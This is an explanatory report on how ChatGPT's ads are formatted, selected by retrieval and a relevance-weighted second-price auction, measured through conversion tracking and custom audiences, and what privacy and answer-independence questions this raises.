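Even so, Sponsored Agents make the difference between ads and answers harder to notice. An ordinary ad is a box with a picture, which looks nothing like a reply from ChatGPT. A Sponsored Agent answers questions in a chat, much as ChatGPT does, but on behalf of an advertiser. OpenAI's policies forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to confuse people, but users depend on the label much more with an agent than with an ordinary ad to know that the replies are advertising.

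### Visual ads during image generation

OpenAI is testing ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. This is the newest format and the first to appear somewhere other than below the answer. *OpenAI Is Testing More Ads In ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on the test on October 5.

Each of these ads shows several images from one advertiser. In *Create ads for ChatGPT*, OpenAI asks for four to six square images, all of which lead to the same page. The ad disappears when the user's own image is ready.

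OpenAI labels the ad and keeps it separate from the picture the user asked for. But the user sees this ad before ChatGPT has delivered anything, whereas someone who gets an ad below an answer can read the answer first and ignore the ad. A clear label also matters more here than below text, because the ad consists of pictures and appears while the user is waiting for one.

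## How an ad is chosen for a conversation

OpenAI picks each ad with software that runs alongside the chat model. The software searches the available ads for ones that fit the conversation, uses a language model to shortlist them and then holds an auction. OpenAI explained the process on October 21, 2026, in a post listed on its *Engineering* page as "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance". (An ad stack is the software that selects and delivers ads.) EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) described the steps a day later.

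### From the chat to the ad

OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT*, a sales page, shows a conversation about building a backyard fence, followed by an ad for a cedar privacy panel from HarborWest Supply Co. It gives only the start and end of the process. The steps in between run as follows, with invented details for the fence:

1. Queries and embeddings. The system turns the conversation into search queries, such as "cedar fence panels". It also produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
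2. Retrieval. The system looks for possible matches in an index of ads. It might find fence panels, a post-hole digger and a landscaping firm.
3. Nomination. A language model with extra training for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. It might leave out the landscaping firm because the user wants to do the work alone.
4. Checks on each candidate. The system checks whether the ad is eligible, whether it is relevant and how likely people are to engage with it.
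5. Campaign rules. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget, spread their spending over time and remove duplicate ads.
6. Auction. A separate tool decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays.
7. Last check. The system drops an ad that seems inappropriate or that arrives too late to display.
8. Display. The ad appears below the reply, and a different model writes a neutral introduction for it.

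Accounts of the language model's role differ slightly. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls it an "orchestrator" that interprets the conversation and runs auctions. According to EconoTimes, the auction tool, not the model, determines the placement and price. Both could be right if the model starts the auction but can't change the result. This division lets OpenAI recompute a price from a formula if an advertiser disputes it, which would be easier than explaining a price that a language model had made up.

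### How the search works

An embedding lets a computer compare texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually none of them stands for anything a person could name. But suppose there were only three, for building, gardening and travel:

| Text | Building | Gardening | Travel | Similarity to the fence chat |
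|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence chat | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ad for a cedar panel | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Ad for a beach hotel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two embeddings are. To calculate it, you multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products and divide by the length of each list. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the cedar panel, the products add up to 0.92 and the lengths are about 0.985 and 0.949, so the similarity is 0.98.

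The chat and the ad don't need to share any words, so an ad for "timber garden screens" could also score well against the fence chat. Search queries work better for exact details, such as a brand name or a panel size, which is probably why OpenAI uses both methods.

Comparing a chat with every ad would be slow, especially now that retailers can connect whole product catalogs. OpenAI therefore uses approximate-neighbor indexes, which organize the embeddings in advance so that a search can check only the most promising ones. This is much faster, but it occasionally misses the best match.

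Retrieval is also crude because messages with different meanings can have similar embeddings. "I want to buy cedar panels" and "I've just bought cedar panels" are close together, but only the first person is likely to buy panels. A language model that interprets the whole chat can tell the two apart, but it would be far too slow to run on every ad in the index, so it makes sense to use it only after the search has narrowed down the ads.

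The quality of the nominations depends on what OpenAI trained the model to do. A model trained on clicks would favor eye-catching ads, while one trained on people's judgments of relevance might nominate duller but more useful ads.

### Why an ad failure doesn't delay the answer

OpenAI keeps the advertising services, models and code separate from the system that generates replies, so replies don't have to wait for ads. If the ad system is slow, the reply appears anyway and the last check drops the late ad. If it is down, the reply appears with no ad below it. OpenAI loses the revenue from one impression, and the user probably doesn't notice.

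Because the ad goes below the reply, the ad system can presumably search and hold its auction during the several seconds it takes to write a long reply. If the ad went at the top, OpenAI would have to either delay the reply or push the text down after the user had started reading.

This arrangement explains why ads don't slow ChatGPT down. It doesn't by itself prove that ads never influence answers, since separate systems can still affect each other through shared data or the company's decisions.

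### What advertisers supply

Advertisers can't choose the conversations where their ads will appear, but they supply much of the material for the match. According to OpenAI's basic guide for advertisers, the ad system considers:

- the context and intent of the current conversation
- the ad's title and text
- the landing page
- context hints, if the advertiser has provided any
- some signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT, if personalization is on

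A context hint is a plain-language description of the conversations, topics or keywords an ad would be relevant to. HarborWest might write "people planning to build their own garden fence and comparing types of wood". Advertisers attach hints to an ad group, which is a set of ads in a campaign that share a maximum bid. The hints guide the matching, but OpenAI doesn't treat them as exact-match keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

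OpenAI also lets advertisers that qualify use "negative phrases" to keep their ads away from certain subjects. It describes this option as a way to meet narrow requirements in a brand's own policies. The option isn't a general tool for steering ads toward better customers.

The ad's wording also affects the match. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises advertisers to be specific and to explain what the product does, who it is for and when it might help. "Six-foot cedar panels for a weekend fence project" gives the system more to compare with the chat than "Quality you can trust", which could describe almost anything, and it gives the user a better reason to click.

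But advertisers don't fully control this wording, because OpenAI's tools can adapt it. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that the automated process can also resize images and change the destination address, and that not all advertisers are comfortable with it. If OpenAI rewrites a headline and the ad then wins more auctions, the advertiser may have trouble telling whether its own hints or OpenAI's edits caused the improvement.

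### How this differs from bidding on keywords

A traditional search ad starts with a keyword. The fence company tells the search engine that it will pay up to $4 for a click from someone who searches for "cedar fence panels", and chooses how closely a search must match that phrase. It can bid more on keywords that bring in better customers.

ChatGPT also matches ads to queries. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, explains that OpenAI's system, rather than the user, writes these queries and that advertisers can't see them. OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to an ad.

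| | Traditional keyword ads | ChatGPT ads |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes | A short search | A conversation, often over several messages |
| The advertiser supplies | Keywords and rules for matching them | Context hints, ad text and a landing page |
| The system matches ads to | The search, or something close to it | Queries and embeddings that it makes from the chat |
| The advertiser sets a bid for | A keyword or a group of keywords | An ad group |
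| The advertiser later sees | Many of the searches that led to its ads | Totals, such as impressions, clicks and spending |

The contrast has become less sharp over the years because Google has loosened its keyword matching and now sells some campaigns that don't need keywords. But a business that is used to seeing people's searches will still notice that ChatGPT doesn't show them.

Suppose HarborWest gets plenty of clicks and no sales. With a list of searches, it might find that its ad was appearing to people who wanted to repair a metal fence, and stop bidding on those searches. In ChatGPT, it can instead split its ads into groups, give each a narrower hint and compare the totals. This is slow, and it isn't very reliable because the system can still show an ad outside the conversations its hint describes.

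Hiding the queries protects users' privacy, because the queries come from their conversations. Someone who asks about a fence may also mention that they need it because of a violent neighbor. If a query included that detail, showing it to the advertiser would reveal part of the chat.

### The auction

OpenAI calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". "Relevance-weighted" means that the highest bidder doesn't automatically win, and "second-price" means that the winner's price depends on the runner-up. The textbook version uses two formulas:

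- Score = bid × relevance
- Winner's price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose three advertisers compete for the space below the chat about fences. A sells cedar panels, B sells freestanding mesh fences and C sells home insurance. Each bids a price per click, and the system gives each ad a relevance score between 0 and 1.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cedar panels | $4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
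| B, mesh fences | $6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| C, home insurance | $8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

A wins with the lowest bid. Its price is B's score of 3.0 divided by A's relevance of 0.9, or $3.33. This is the least A could have bid without falling behind, because it would make A's score equal to B's.

The method can also earn OpenAI more than simply choosing the highest bid. Imagine that the relevance figures were click-through rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 percent. Over 1,000 impressions, A would get nine clicks at $3.33 each and pay $30. If the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, C would pay $6 for each of two clicks, or $12 in total. (For advertisers that pay by the impression, the system has to convert the bids before it can compare them.)

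When only one space is for sale, this kind of auction gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $4 to A, bidding $10 wouldn't change the price A pays in this auction, but could make it pay more than $4 in another. Bidding $3.30 would lose the space to B, although A would have been willing to pay $3.33. Advertisers have less reason to bid a click's full worth when several ads appear together, as they could in OpenAI's tall shopping format. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) showed that advertisers could sometimes gain by bidding less than a click was worth when search engines sold several positions under this type of rule.

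B could win by bidding more than $7.20 a click, but that is above the $6 it was willing to pay. It could also beat A at its current bid by improving its ad enough to raise its relevance above 0.6. C would need to bid more than $18 a click to win.

A weakness of this formula is that a high enough bid can make up for almost any lack of relevance. If C bid $20, an insurance ad would appear below a chat about fences. A separate relevance check, like the one in step 4, can prevent this by removing weak matches regardless of the bid.

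The runner-up affects the winner's price even though its ad never appears. Without B, A would have to beat only C, and A's price would fall to $1.78. So the eligibility and budget checks need to come before the auction. Otherwise an ad that couldn't have run might finish second and raise the winner's price.

OpenAI has not published the exact weights it uses, and they can change which ad wins and how much the advertiser pays. Suppose it multiplied each bid by the square root of relevance. The scores would be about 3.8 for A, 4.2 for B and 3.6 for C, so B would win and pay $5.37. If OpenAI squared relevance instead, A would win and pay $1.85. An outsider can't tell which of these is closer to the real system. OpenAI's stated aim of maximizing value for both advertisers and users doesn't help much, since any of these rules could fit it.

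### What several messages add

People often type only a few words into a search engine. In a chat, they also explain their goals, priorities and constraints, as OpenAI pointed out in its August announcement on the growth of its ad business. Its examples include planning a renovation and choosing software for a business.

Suppose the user in the fence chat first asks how to build a backyard fence, which suits A's cedar panels. In the next message, the user mentions a dog that needs to stay in the yard. In the third, they explain that they rent the house and can't dig holes, which makes cedar panels on concrete posts a poor choice. If A's relevance drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, its score falls to 1.6, and B wins with its freestanding fence and pays $3.20.

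No bid has changed, and neither advertiser has learned anything about the dog or the lease. This outcome is the best argument for OpenAI's design, because the user gets an ad for something they could use and B reaches a customer whose first message gave little sign of wanting its product.

A longer chat also gives the system more chances to choose an unsuitable ad. If the same user moves on to a child's math homework, the fence is still part of the conversation. An ad for mesh fencing below an explanation of fractions might be useful, but it would look misplaced. There is no obviously correct rule for how quickly an old topic should stop influencing the choice of ad.

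### How often ads appear and whether they fit

ChatGPT shows ads far more often when people ask about products, such as the best running shoes, than when they ask about subjects like the French Revolution. This probably explains much of the gap between the 26 percent rate that SE Ranking found for commercial prompts and the 3 percent rate that Lurie and her colleagues found in simulated conversations.

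Some ad spaces go unsold. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers can now set budgets, place bids and upload ads for ChatGPT through two outside companies' software. More bidders should fill more of these spaces. They should also raise prices, even when the same ad wins, because the runner-up's score will tend to be higher. But they can't fill a space left empty because the conversation is sensitive or the ad arrived late.

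There is much less evidence on whether the ads are relevant. In March, OpenAI reported "low dismissal rates" and continuing improvements in relevance, but gave no figures for either. The update also appears in *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), the Filipino version of its launch post. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence of relevance, since most people will scroll past an irrelevant ad rather than make the extra effort to hide it.

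In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) found that ads appeared in conversations on irrelevant topics. Users still clicked on them at a reasonable rate, but the problem came after the click.

This combination is plausible because people click out of curiosity or by accident, and some will click on an ad for a fence without planning to build one. A system that learns mainly from clicks could get better at finding these people while doing little for advertisers. Reports of what people do on an advertiser's site can help correct this, and OpenAI lets advertisers optimize a campaign for purchases or other conversions instead of clicks.

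Matching can fail in other ways too:

- The person has already bought the product or has ruled it out, and the system misses this.
- The chat and the ad share a subject but not a purpose. Someone who wants to get rid of an old fence doesn't need a new one.
- No advertiser sells what the person wants, so the best ad available is only loosely related.
- The index misses a good ad, so the language model never gets a chance to nominate it.

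A proper test would show people a sample of real conversations and the ads that followed, and ask them to rate how well each ad fit. It would also include some ads chosen at random, to measure how much the matching improves the fit. OpenAI has the data for this test, but outside researchers must rely on simulated chats, which lack the history and odd details of real ones.

### Ads inside the answer

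Researchers have published proposals for systems that put advertising into the generated text itself, but OpenAI doesn't describe its own system this way.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, by Dütting, Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), describes the most radical of these designs. Each advertiser has its own language model and bids for influence over a shared text as it is written, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one version, the system averages the models' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to higher bids.

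Suppose an airline bids $2 and a hotel bids $1, and the next word will be either "flight" or "resort". The airline's model gives "flight" a probability of 80 percent, and the hotel's model gives it 10 percent. The average weighted by bid is about 57 percent, so "flight" is still the more likely word, but the hotel's model has made it less likely than it would be with the airline's model alone. The resulting text may promote both businesses, though neither wrote it.

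*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, by Hajiaghayi, Lahaie, Rezaei and Shin (2024), describes a system closer to what OpenAI does. It runs an auction for each segment of the reply, such as a paragraph, and a language model works the winning ad into the text. It also multiplies bids by relevance, but each ad's chance of winning is proportional to the result. With the scores from the fence example, A would win 43.9 percent of the time, B 36.6 percent and C 19.5 percent. Smaller advertisers would get some exposure, but the home insurance company would appear in nearly a fifth of segments.

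*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes a different approach. The system generates several complete replies and chooses among them based on their value to advertisers and how likely the original model would be to give them. It charges advertisers so that their best strategy is to report those values truthfully. This doesn't align advertisers' interests with the user's, so someone still has to decide how far an advertiser may change the reply the user would otherwise have received.

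OpenAI gives up some commercial value by keeping ads in a box below the answer. Users can stop reading before they reach the box, while a recommendation in the middle of an answer would be much harder to skip. OpenAI also has less space to sell, since a five-paragraph reply could in principle carry an ad in each paragraph. And it can't blend an ad into the advice, for example by mentioning a brand of cedar panel when the user needs to choose one.

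In return, OpenAI can clearly label the whole ad. This is difficult when an advertiser has only shifted the odds of certain words, because no particular sentence is the ad. OpenAI can also check an ad's text before it runs, which is impossible if a model generates it during the conversation. Billing is simpler too, because an advertiser pays for a box that appeared or a link that someone clicked, rather than for a slight change in a paragraph's wording.

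OpenAI's newer tools can adapt an ad's headline to each conversation, so OpenAI can no longer rely entirely on checking the advertiser's original wording. The headline still appears inside the labeled box.

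## What data the ads use and what advertisers receive

OpenAI uses people's conversations to choose ads and promises that advertisers never see those conversations. Its technical documentation is consistent with that promise, but someone who clicks an ad can give the advertiser a clue about what they were discussing. Advertisers send OpenAI much more data about individuals than they get back.

### What goes into choosing an ad

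Every ad can use the current chat thread and basic context such as the user's language and general location. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union also lists the time of day and device type.

If personalization is on, OpenAI can also use:

- past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user
- the user's history with ads, such as which ones they hid or clicked
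- ChatGPT's personalized replies in the current thread

Personalized replies can bring information from old chats into a new one. Suppose a user told ChatGPT in the spring that she had a baby. When she asks for weekend trips in the fall, ChatGPT might suggest hotels with cribs, even though she hasn't mentioned the baby in that chat. OpenAI lists such replies only under personalization, which suggests that its ad system doesn't use them when the setting is off. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system would separate them from the rest of the chat.

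With personalization off, OpenAI promises not to use other threads, ad history or saved topics. It can still use the entire current thread, so the setting excludes less data for someone who keeps one conversation going for months.

### The controls

Users on the Free plan and Go can change these settings under "Ad controls":

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Personalize ads | When off, ads depend on the current thread and basic context. The user still sees ads |
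| Past chats and memory | When off, other chats and memory don't affect ads, but the user's history with ads still can |
| History and Topics | Shows the ads a user has seen or interacted with, and the topics OpenAI uses to choose ads |
| Delete ads data | Clears the history and topics but leaves chats alone. OpenAI can take up to 30 days to remove the data from its servers |
| Go ad-free (Free plan only) | Removes ads in return for lower limits and fewer tools |

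OpenAI's help page shows the two personalization switches turned on, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether that is the default for new users. The memory switch depends on a separate ChatGPT setting. At the February launch, technology analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas found the switch grayed out on his account because he had already disabled memory, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026).

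Hiding an ad removes it, but also gives OpenAI a signal about the user's tastes if personalization is on. Viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but a conversation that starts with "Ask ChatGPT" can come up in later chats like any other. Deleting ads data doesn't delete the chats, so if a user leaves both switches on, OpenAI can presumably infer many of the same interests again.

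Personalized ads still seem to be unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI's help page for users still listed the exclusion in October, and its *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* advises against using customer lists there "while ads personalization is unavailable". However, Cornelißen found that OpenAI's EU privacy policy already describes personalized ads, which would require the user's consent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before such ads begin.

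### What "never sold" and "aggregate" mean

OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers. Companies pay for their ads to appear in suitable conversations, and OpenAI does not give them the information it uses to find those conversations. The promise therefore prevents OpenAI from giving advertisers a list of people who asked about fences, for example, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from using those people's chats to make money.

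OpenAI says it doesn't give advertisers a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection). Advertisers get "aggregated, non-identifying information" about how their ads perform. For example, a report might show 40,000 impressions and 272 clicks without identifying the people who saw or clicked the ads.

The aggregate information advertisers receive has expanded over time. In February it consisted of figures such as views and clicks. AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI's New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth* reported that new tools would also let advertisers track visits to a landing page and products added to a cart. In August OpenAI began to report "view-through" conversions, which are purchases or other actions people take within a day of seeing an ad without clicking it. OpenAI had not announced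 the change, but PPC Land found it in the company's documentation and reported it in *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*.

Aggregation also gives people little protection when the numbers are small. If a shop makes one sale on Tuesday and its report for Tuesday shows one conversion, the shop knows which customer the report counted. OpenAI's guide to conversion measurement doesn't mention a minimum number of people for a report.

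### From a click to a purchase

To report a purchase, OpenAI has to connect something that happened in ChatGPT with something that happened on another company's website. It does this with a code in the link, together with data that the advertiser sends back. For the fence company from the earlier examples, HarborWest, the process would run like this:

1. The user clicks the ad for cedar panels. OpenAI adds a code called oppref to the end of the web address.
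2. HarborWest's page opens. The OpenAI pixel, a piece of code that HarborWest has put on its site, reads oppref and saves it in a cookie for 30 days. It also saves a random number that identifies the browser, in a cookie that lasts a year.
3. The user looks around and puts two panels in the cart. The pixel can report each of these actions to OpenAI with the time, the products and their prices.
4. The user pays. The pixel reports the order, and HarborWest's own server can report it too, through the Conversions API. Both reports carry the same order number, so OpenAI counts the sale once.
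5. OpenAI uses oppref to match the order to the click, and checks that the order came soon enough after it.
6. HarborWest's campaign report shows one more conversion.

HarborWest can store oppref and send it back, but isn't supposed to be able to read it. OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel* calls it a "privacy-preserving identifier". The sample oppref in OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* begins with "gAAAAA", as does text encrypted in Fernet, a common encryption format. If this is Fernet, anyone can read when OpenAI created the code, but only someone with the key can read the rest. An outsider watching the traffic can see the code travel from ChatGPT to the shop and back to OpenAI without learning what it contains.

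The code can get lost, for example if the user clicks the ad on a phone and buys the panels on a laptop. OpenAI then tries to match the order by other means, such as the customer's email address. The pixel can detect contact details that people type into forms on the advertiser's site, and it hashes these details before sending them. Hashing turns text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same email address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match.

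OpenAI never receives the raw address this way, but a company that already has the address can still identify the customer from the hash. Hashing also isn't strong protection for phone numbers, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds.

OpenAI turned on this automatic matching by default for new pixels and said it would do the same for existing ones on August 17, unless the advertiser opted out. If OpenAI can't match an order to anyone, it may estimate from general patterns whether an ad led to it, so some conversions in a report can be estimates.

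### What advertisers send to OpenAI

The privacy pledge covers data that goes from OpenAI to advertisers. Most of the personal data in this process goes the other way.

Through the Conversions API, an advertiser can send OpenAI hashed names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with the customer's city and postal code. It can also send the unhashed IP address, browser user-agent string and Android advertising ID. OpenAI's *Conversions API* has categories for purchases in a physical store and for phone calls, so the events an advertiser reports can also happen offline.

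OpenAI recommends that advertisers send all their conversions, not just those with an oppref code. It needs the rest to find people who saw an ad and bought something without clicking. OpenAI can't know in advance which customers those are, so a shop that follows this advice also reports purchases by people who never saw its ad, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT.

OpenAI also now accepts more kinds of data from advertisers. In an earlier version of its *Conversions API* instructions, OpenAI told advertisers not to send phone numbers, even hashed ones. The newer version allows hashed phone numbers and names, as well as Android advertising IDs.

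The switches in ChatGPT don't seem to let users control the data that the pixel on an advertiser's website sends to OpenAI. The website has to ask for consent where the law requires it. The pixel sends data from the start unless the site tells it to wait or it finds a stored refusal. An advertiser can mark an event so that OpenAI won't use it for future personalization, but events don't carry that mark by default.

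OpenAI states that it "does not currently use" data from the pixel or the Conversions API for "user-level personalization". If that is right, buying a tent from an advertiser won't by itself bring up ads for sleeping bags. OpenAI does use the data more broadly. When it introduced the tools in May, it wrote that better measurement would help it show more relevant ads. For example, it could learn that people planning a camping trip tend to buy from one shop, without using any one person's purchases to target that person. But "currently" leaves room for a change, and OpenAI would already be receiving the data it needed.

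### Custom audiences

Advertisers can also send OpenAI lists of people they want to reach or avoid, which OpenAI calls custom audiences. PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self-serve expands* described the feature in May, nine days after Ads Manager opened. The feature appeared in more accounts in July.

An advertiser uploads email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI looks for users who match. The advertiser can then use the list in three ways:

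- Inclusion: only people on the list can see the campaign's ads.
- Exclusion: people on the list can't see them. A meal-kit company might exclude its existing subscribers.
- Bid adjustment: the advertiser's maximum bid rises or falls for people on the list, from a tenth of the usual amount to ten times as much.

With a multiplier of 2, HarborWest's $4 bid for a click would become $8 whenever a past customer asked about fences. Its ad would be more likely to win the auction, even though the conversation was the same.

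In February, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". The main one for custom audiences is that a list must match at least 25,000 ChatGPT users before an advertiser can use it for inclusion or bid adjustments. Advertisers can use lists with fewer matches only for exclusion. If half of an advertiser's contacts used ChatGPT with the same contact details, the advertiser would need a list of about 50,000 contacts to reach the minimum.

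OpenAI requires at least 25,000 people to remain in the audience after exclusions. Otherwise, an advertiser could target one person by including a list of 25,000 people and excluding the other 24,999.

Stopping an advertiser from padding a list is harder. A company that wanted to reach 200 particular people could add them to a list of 25,000 others and write a context hint that suited mainly the 200. It couldn't choose exactly who saw the ad, because OpenAI treats hints as guidance and doesn't show which users matched. But the number of people who see an ad can be much smaller than the list, and OpenAI's guide to custom audiences doesn't set a minimum for it.

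Custom audiences fit the February promise if "narrow" means aiming at one person or a small group by name. They fit less well with what OpenAI told users at launch, which was that it chose ads based on conversations and earlier behavior in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page for users now lists advertisers' "targeting selections" among the things that affect ads, but it doesn't explain that these can include a list containing the user's phone number.

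It is also unclear whether turning off personalization takes someone out of these audiences. OpenAI's advice to avoid custom audiences in Europe suggests that they depend on personalization, but OpenAI doesn't say so on its help page for users.

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, reported that OpenAI's terms require advertisers to build the lists from their own customers' data and bar lists from data brokers. OpenAI would have trouble checking this from the file alone, since a bought email address looks the same as any other. Specialist companies such as LiveRamp, which connects companies' customer records with advertising systems, may also help with the matching. Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*, relayed a report that LiveRamp was extending its work with OpenAI to ChatGPT ads.

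### A reporter's test and OpenAI's reply

The most direct outside test of these tools came from the news site 404 Media, which bought two ads in ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes the ads. Both began, "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats," and linked to the site's earlier report on Project Lily, in which contractors read real users' prompts. 404 Media used a context hint to aim the ads at people asking about privacy or AI.

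Cox acknowledged that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in advertising, but he worried that users might not know about it or might assume that what they typed was private. Zach Edwards, a co-founder of the ad-data research company DecryptAds, told him that OpenAI was behaving like other big companies that begin to make money from their audiences, "boiling the frog and hoping their users won't notice the privacy implications".

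OpenAI replied that being on a list isn't enough to make an ad appear, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. Dellinger (2026) noted in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that hiding the matches has the benefit of preventing anyone from using the tool to find a person's ChatGPT profile.

Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes the raw email addresses and phone numbers that advertisers upload, as Meta does. OpenAI answered only that advertisers can upload either raw or hashed data. Deleting the uploaded file doesn't delete the audience, which the advertiser can keep using and adding to, so OpenAI must keep some record of who is in it.

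Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) quotes Edwards calling for stronger data-broker laws. He wants advertisers that share sensitive personal details with companies like OpenAI to have to register as brokers and give people a clear way to have their data removed. At present, people who want to get off a shop's list first have to know that the list exists.

### What a click can reveal

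An advertiser can learn something about a chat without seeing it. Suppose a résumé-writing service creates a group of ads with the context hint "people thinking about leaving their job". A woman clicks one of the ads and signs up with her name and email address. The service can guess that she has been talking to ChatGPT about quitting.

Ads Manager makes it easy for an advertiser to link a topic to an individual visitor. PPC Land found that advertisers can have the IDs of the campaign, ad group and ad added to the landing page's address. An advertiser that uses a different ad group for each topic can then see from the address which topic brought each visitor. OpenAI's reports contain only totals, but each click reaches the advertiser's site separately, with these IDs attached. The site also receives the visitor's IP address, as any website does, although OpenAI doesn't send it.

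The accuracy of the guess depends on how well OpenAI matches ads to conversations. For example, the service's ad might appear 1,000 times, including 900 times in chats about leaving a job. If 1 percent of people in those chats click and 0.2 percent of the others do, the ad gets nine clicks from the first group and an average of 0.2 from the second. About 98 percent of the clicks then come from people who were discussing leaving a job. If only half of the impressions were in such chats, the figure would still be about 83 percent.

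The service wouldn't know these percentages, and its guess about the woman could be wrong. OpenAI doesn't treat hints as strict rules, and it sometimes shows ads in unrelated conversations. With personalization on, the ad might reflect something she said weeks ago. But an advertiser can improve its guess by entering prompts and seeing which ads appear. A site called ChatGPT Ad Library does this and has recorded at least 43,410 ads, according to Bot Mutiny.

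Search advertisers can often see people's actual searches, so this problem isn't unique to ChatGPT. But people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine, and a hint can describe a person's situation as well as a product. In November 2024, before ChatGPT had ads, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, subtitled "sharing your thoughts with advertisers", considered whether the advertising industry would move into chatbots next.

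OpenAI's rules on sensitive conversations should prevent some of the worst cases, such as a click that reveals a serious illness. But they don't cover private subjects that aren't on OpenAI's list, such as wanting to leave a job.

OpenAI's pledge that "conversations stay private" holds if it means that advertisers don't receive chats, but it is too strong if it means that they learn nothing about what people discussed. OpenAI's instructions for advertisers don't describe any way to get chats, though the company leaves open giving advertisers other kinds of measurement over time.

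View-through conversions could create the same problem for people who never click. If the résumé service ran a separate campaign for people leaving their jobs and had one new customer and one view-through conversion on the same day, it could infer that the customer had probably seen the ad in ChatGPT. OpenAI could make such guesses harder by hiding small numbers in its reports and keeping ad-group IDs out of web addresses, but advertisers would lose some of the detail they use to decide which ads are worth paying for.

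## Whether ads can influence ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Its ad system is separate, so the crudest violation, in which an advertiser pays for words in a reply, is unlikely. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check the rest of the promise, and some kinds of commercial influence wouldn't pass through the ad system.

### What exactly OpenAI has promised

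OpenAI pledged in its January announcement that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and called this "Answer independence". It added that it optimizes answers for what is "most helpful to you", and that ads are always separate and clearly labeled.

Elsewhere in the post, Simo wrote more broadly that users need to trust that responses are driven by what is "objectively useful, never by advertising". By August 31, OpenAI was also using "advertising" in the pledge itself. The difference matters because OpenAI could keep the ads shown below replies away from the chat model and still let its advertising business affect how it trains that model. The broader wording rules out both kinds of influence.

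The pledge is hard to test on a single answer. If someone asks which tent to buy, several recommendations may be equally reasonable, and a model could switch from one to another without writing anything that looks wrong. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, therefore define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

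- Influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance of recommending it without

Suppose ChatGPT recommends HarborWest's cedar panels in 26 percent of chats about fences, but would do so in only 20 percent if OpenAI had no ad business. The influence is then 6 percentage points, and nobody could detect it by reading one chat.

Qiu and Mei also point out possible causes other than advertisers' payments. A company can favor its own products, and outsiders can write web pages designed to win a chatbot's recommendation. HarborWest could appear in more answers without paying OpenAI.

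### Four ways the pledge could fail

- Paid text: an advertiser buys words in the answer.
- Tilted answers: ChatGPT favors advertisers in its recommendations, although nobody has bought particular words.
- Commercial training or design: OpenAI shapes ChatGPT so that more conversations turn to things people can buy.
- Longer use: ChatGPT's answers encourage people to keep chatting, which makes room for more ads.

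The separate ad system protects well against paid text in ChatGPT's answers. The chat model normally has no access to the ads, and the auction sells only a box below the reply. OpenAI executive Asad Awan described ads as visually and technically separate from answers on the company's podcast, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no chatbot company that had disclosed an open auction for space inside generated text.

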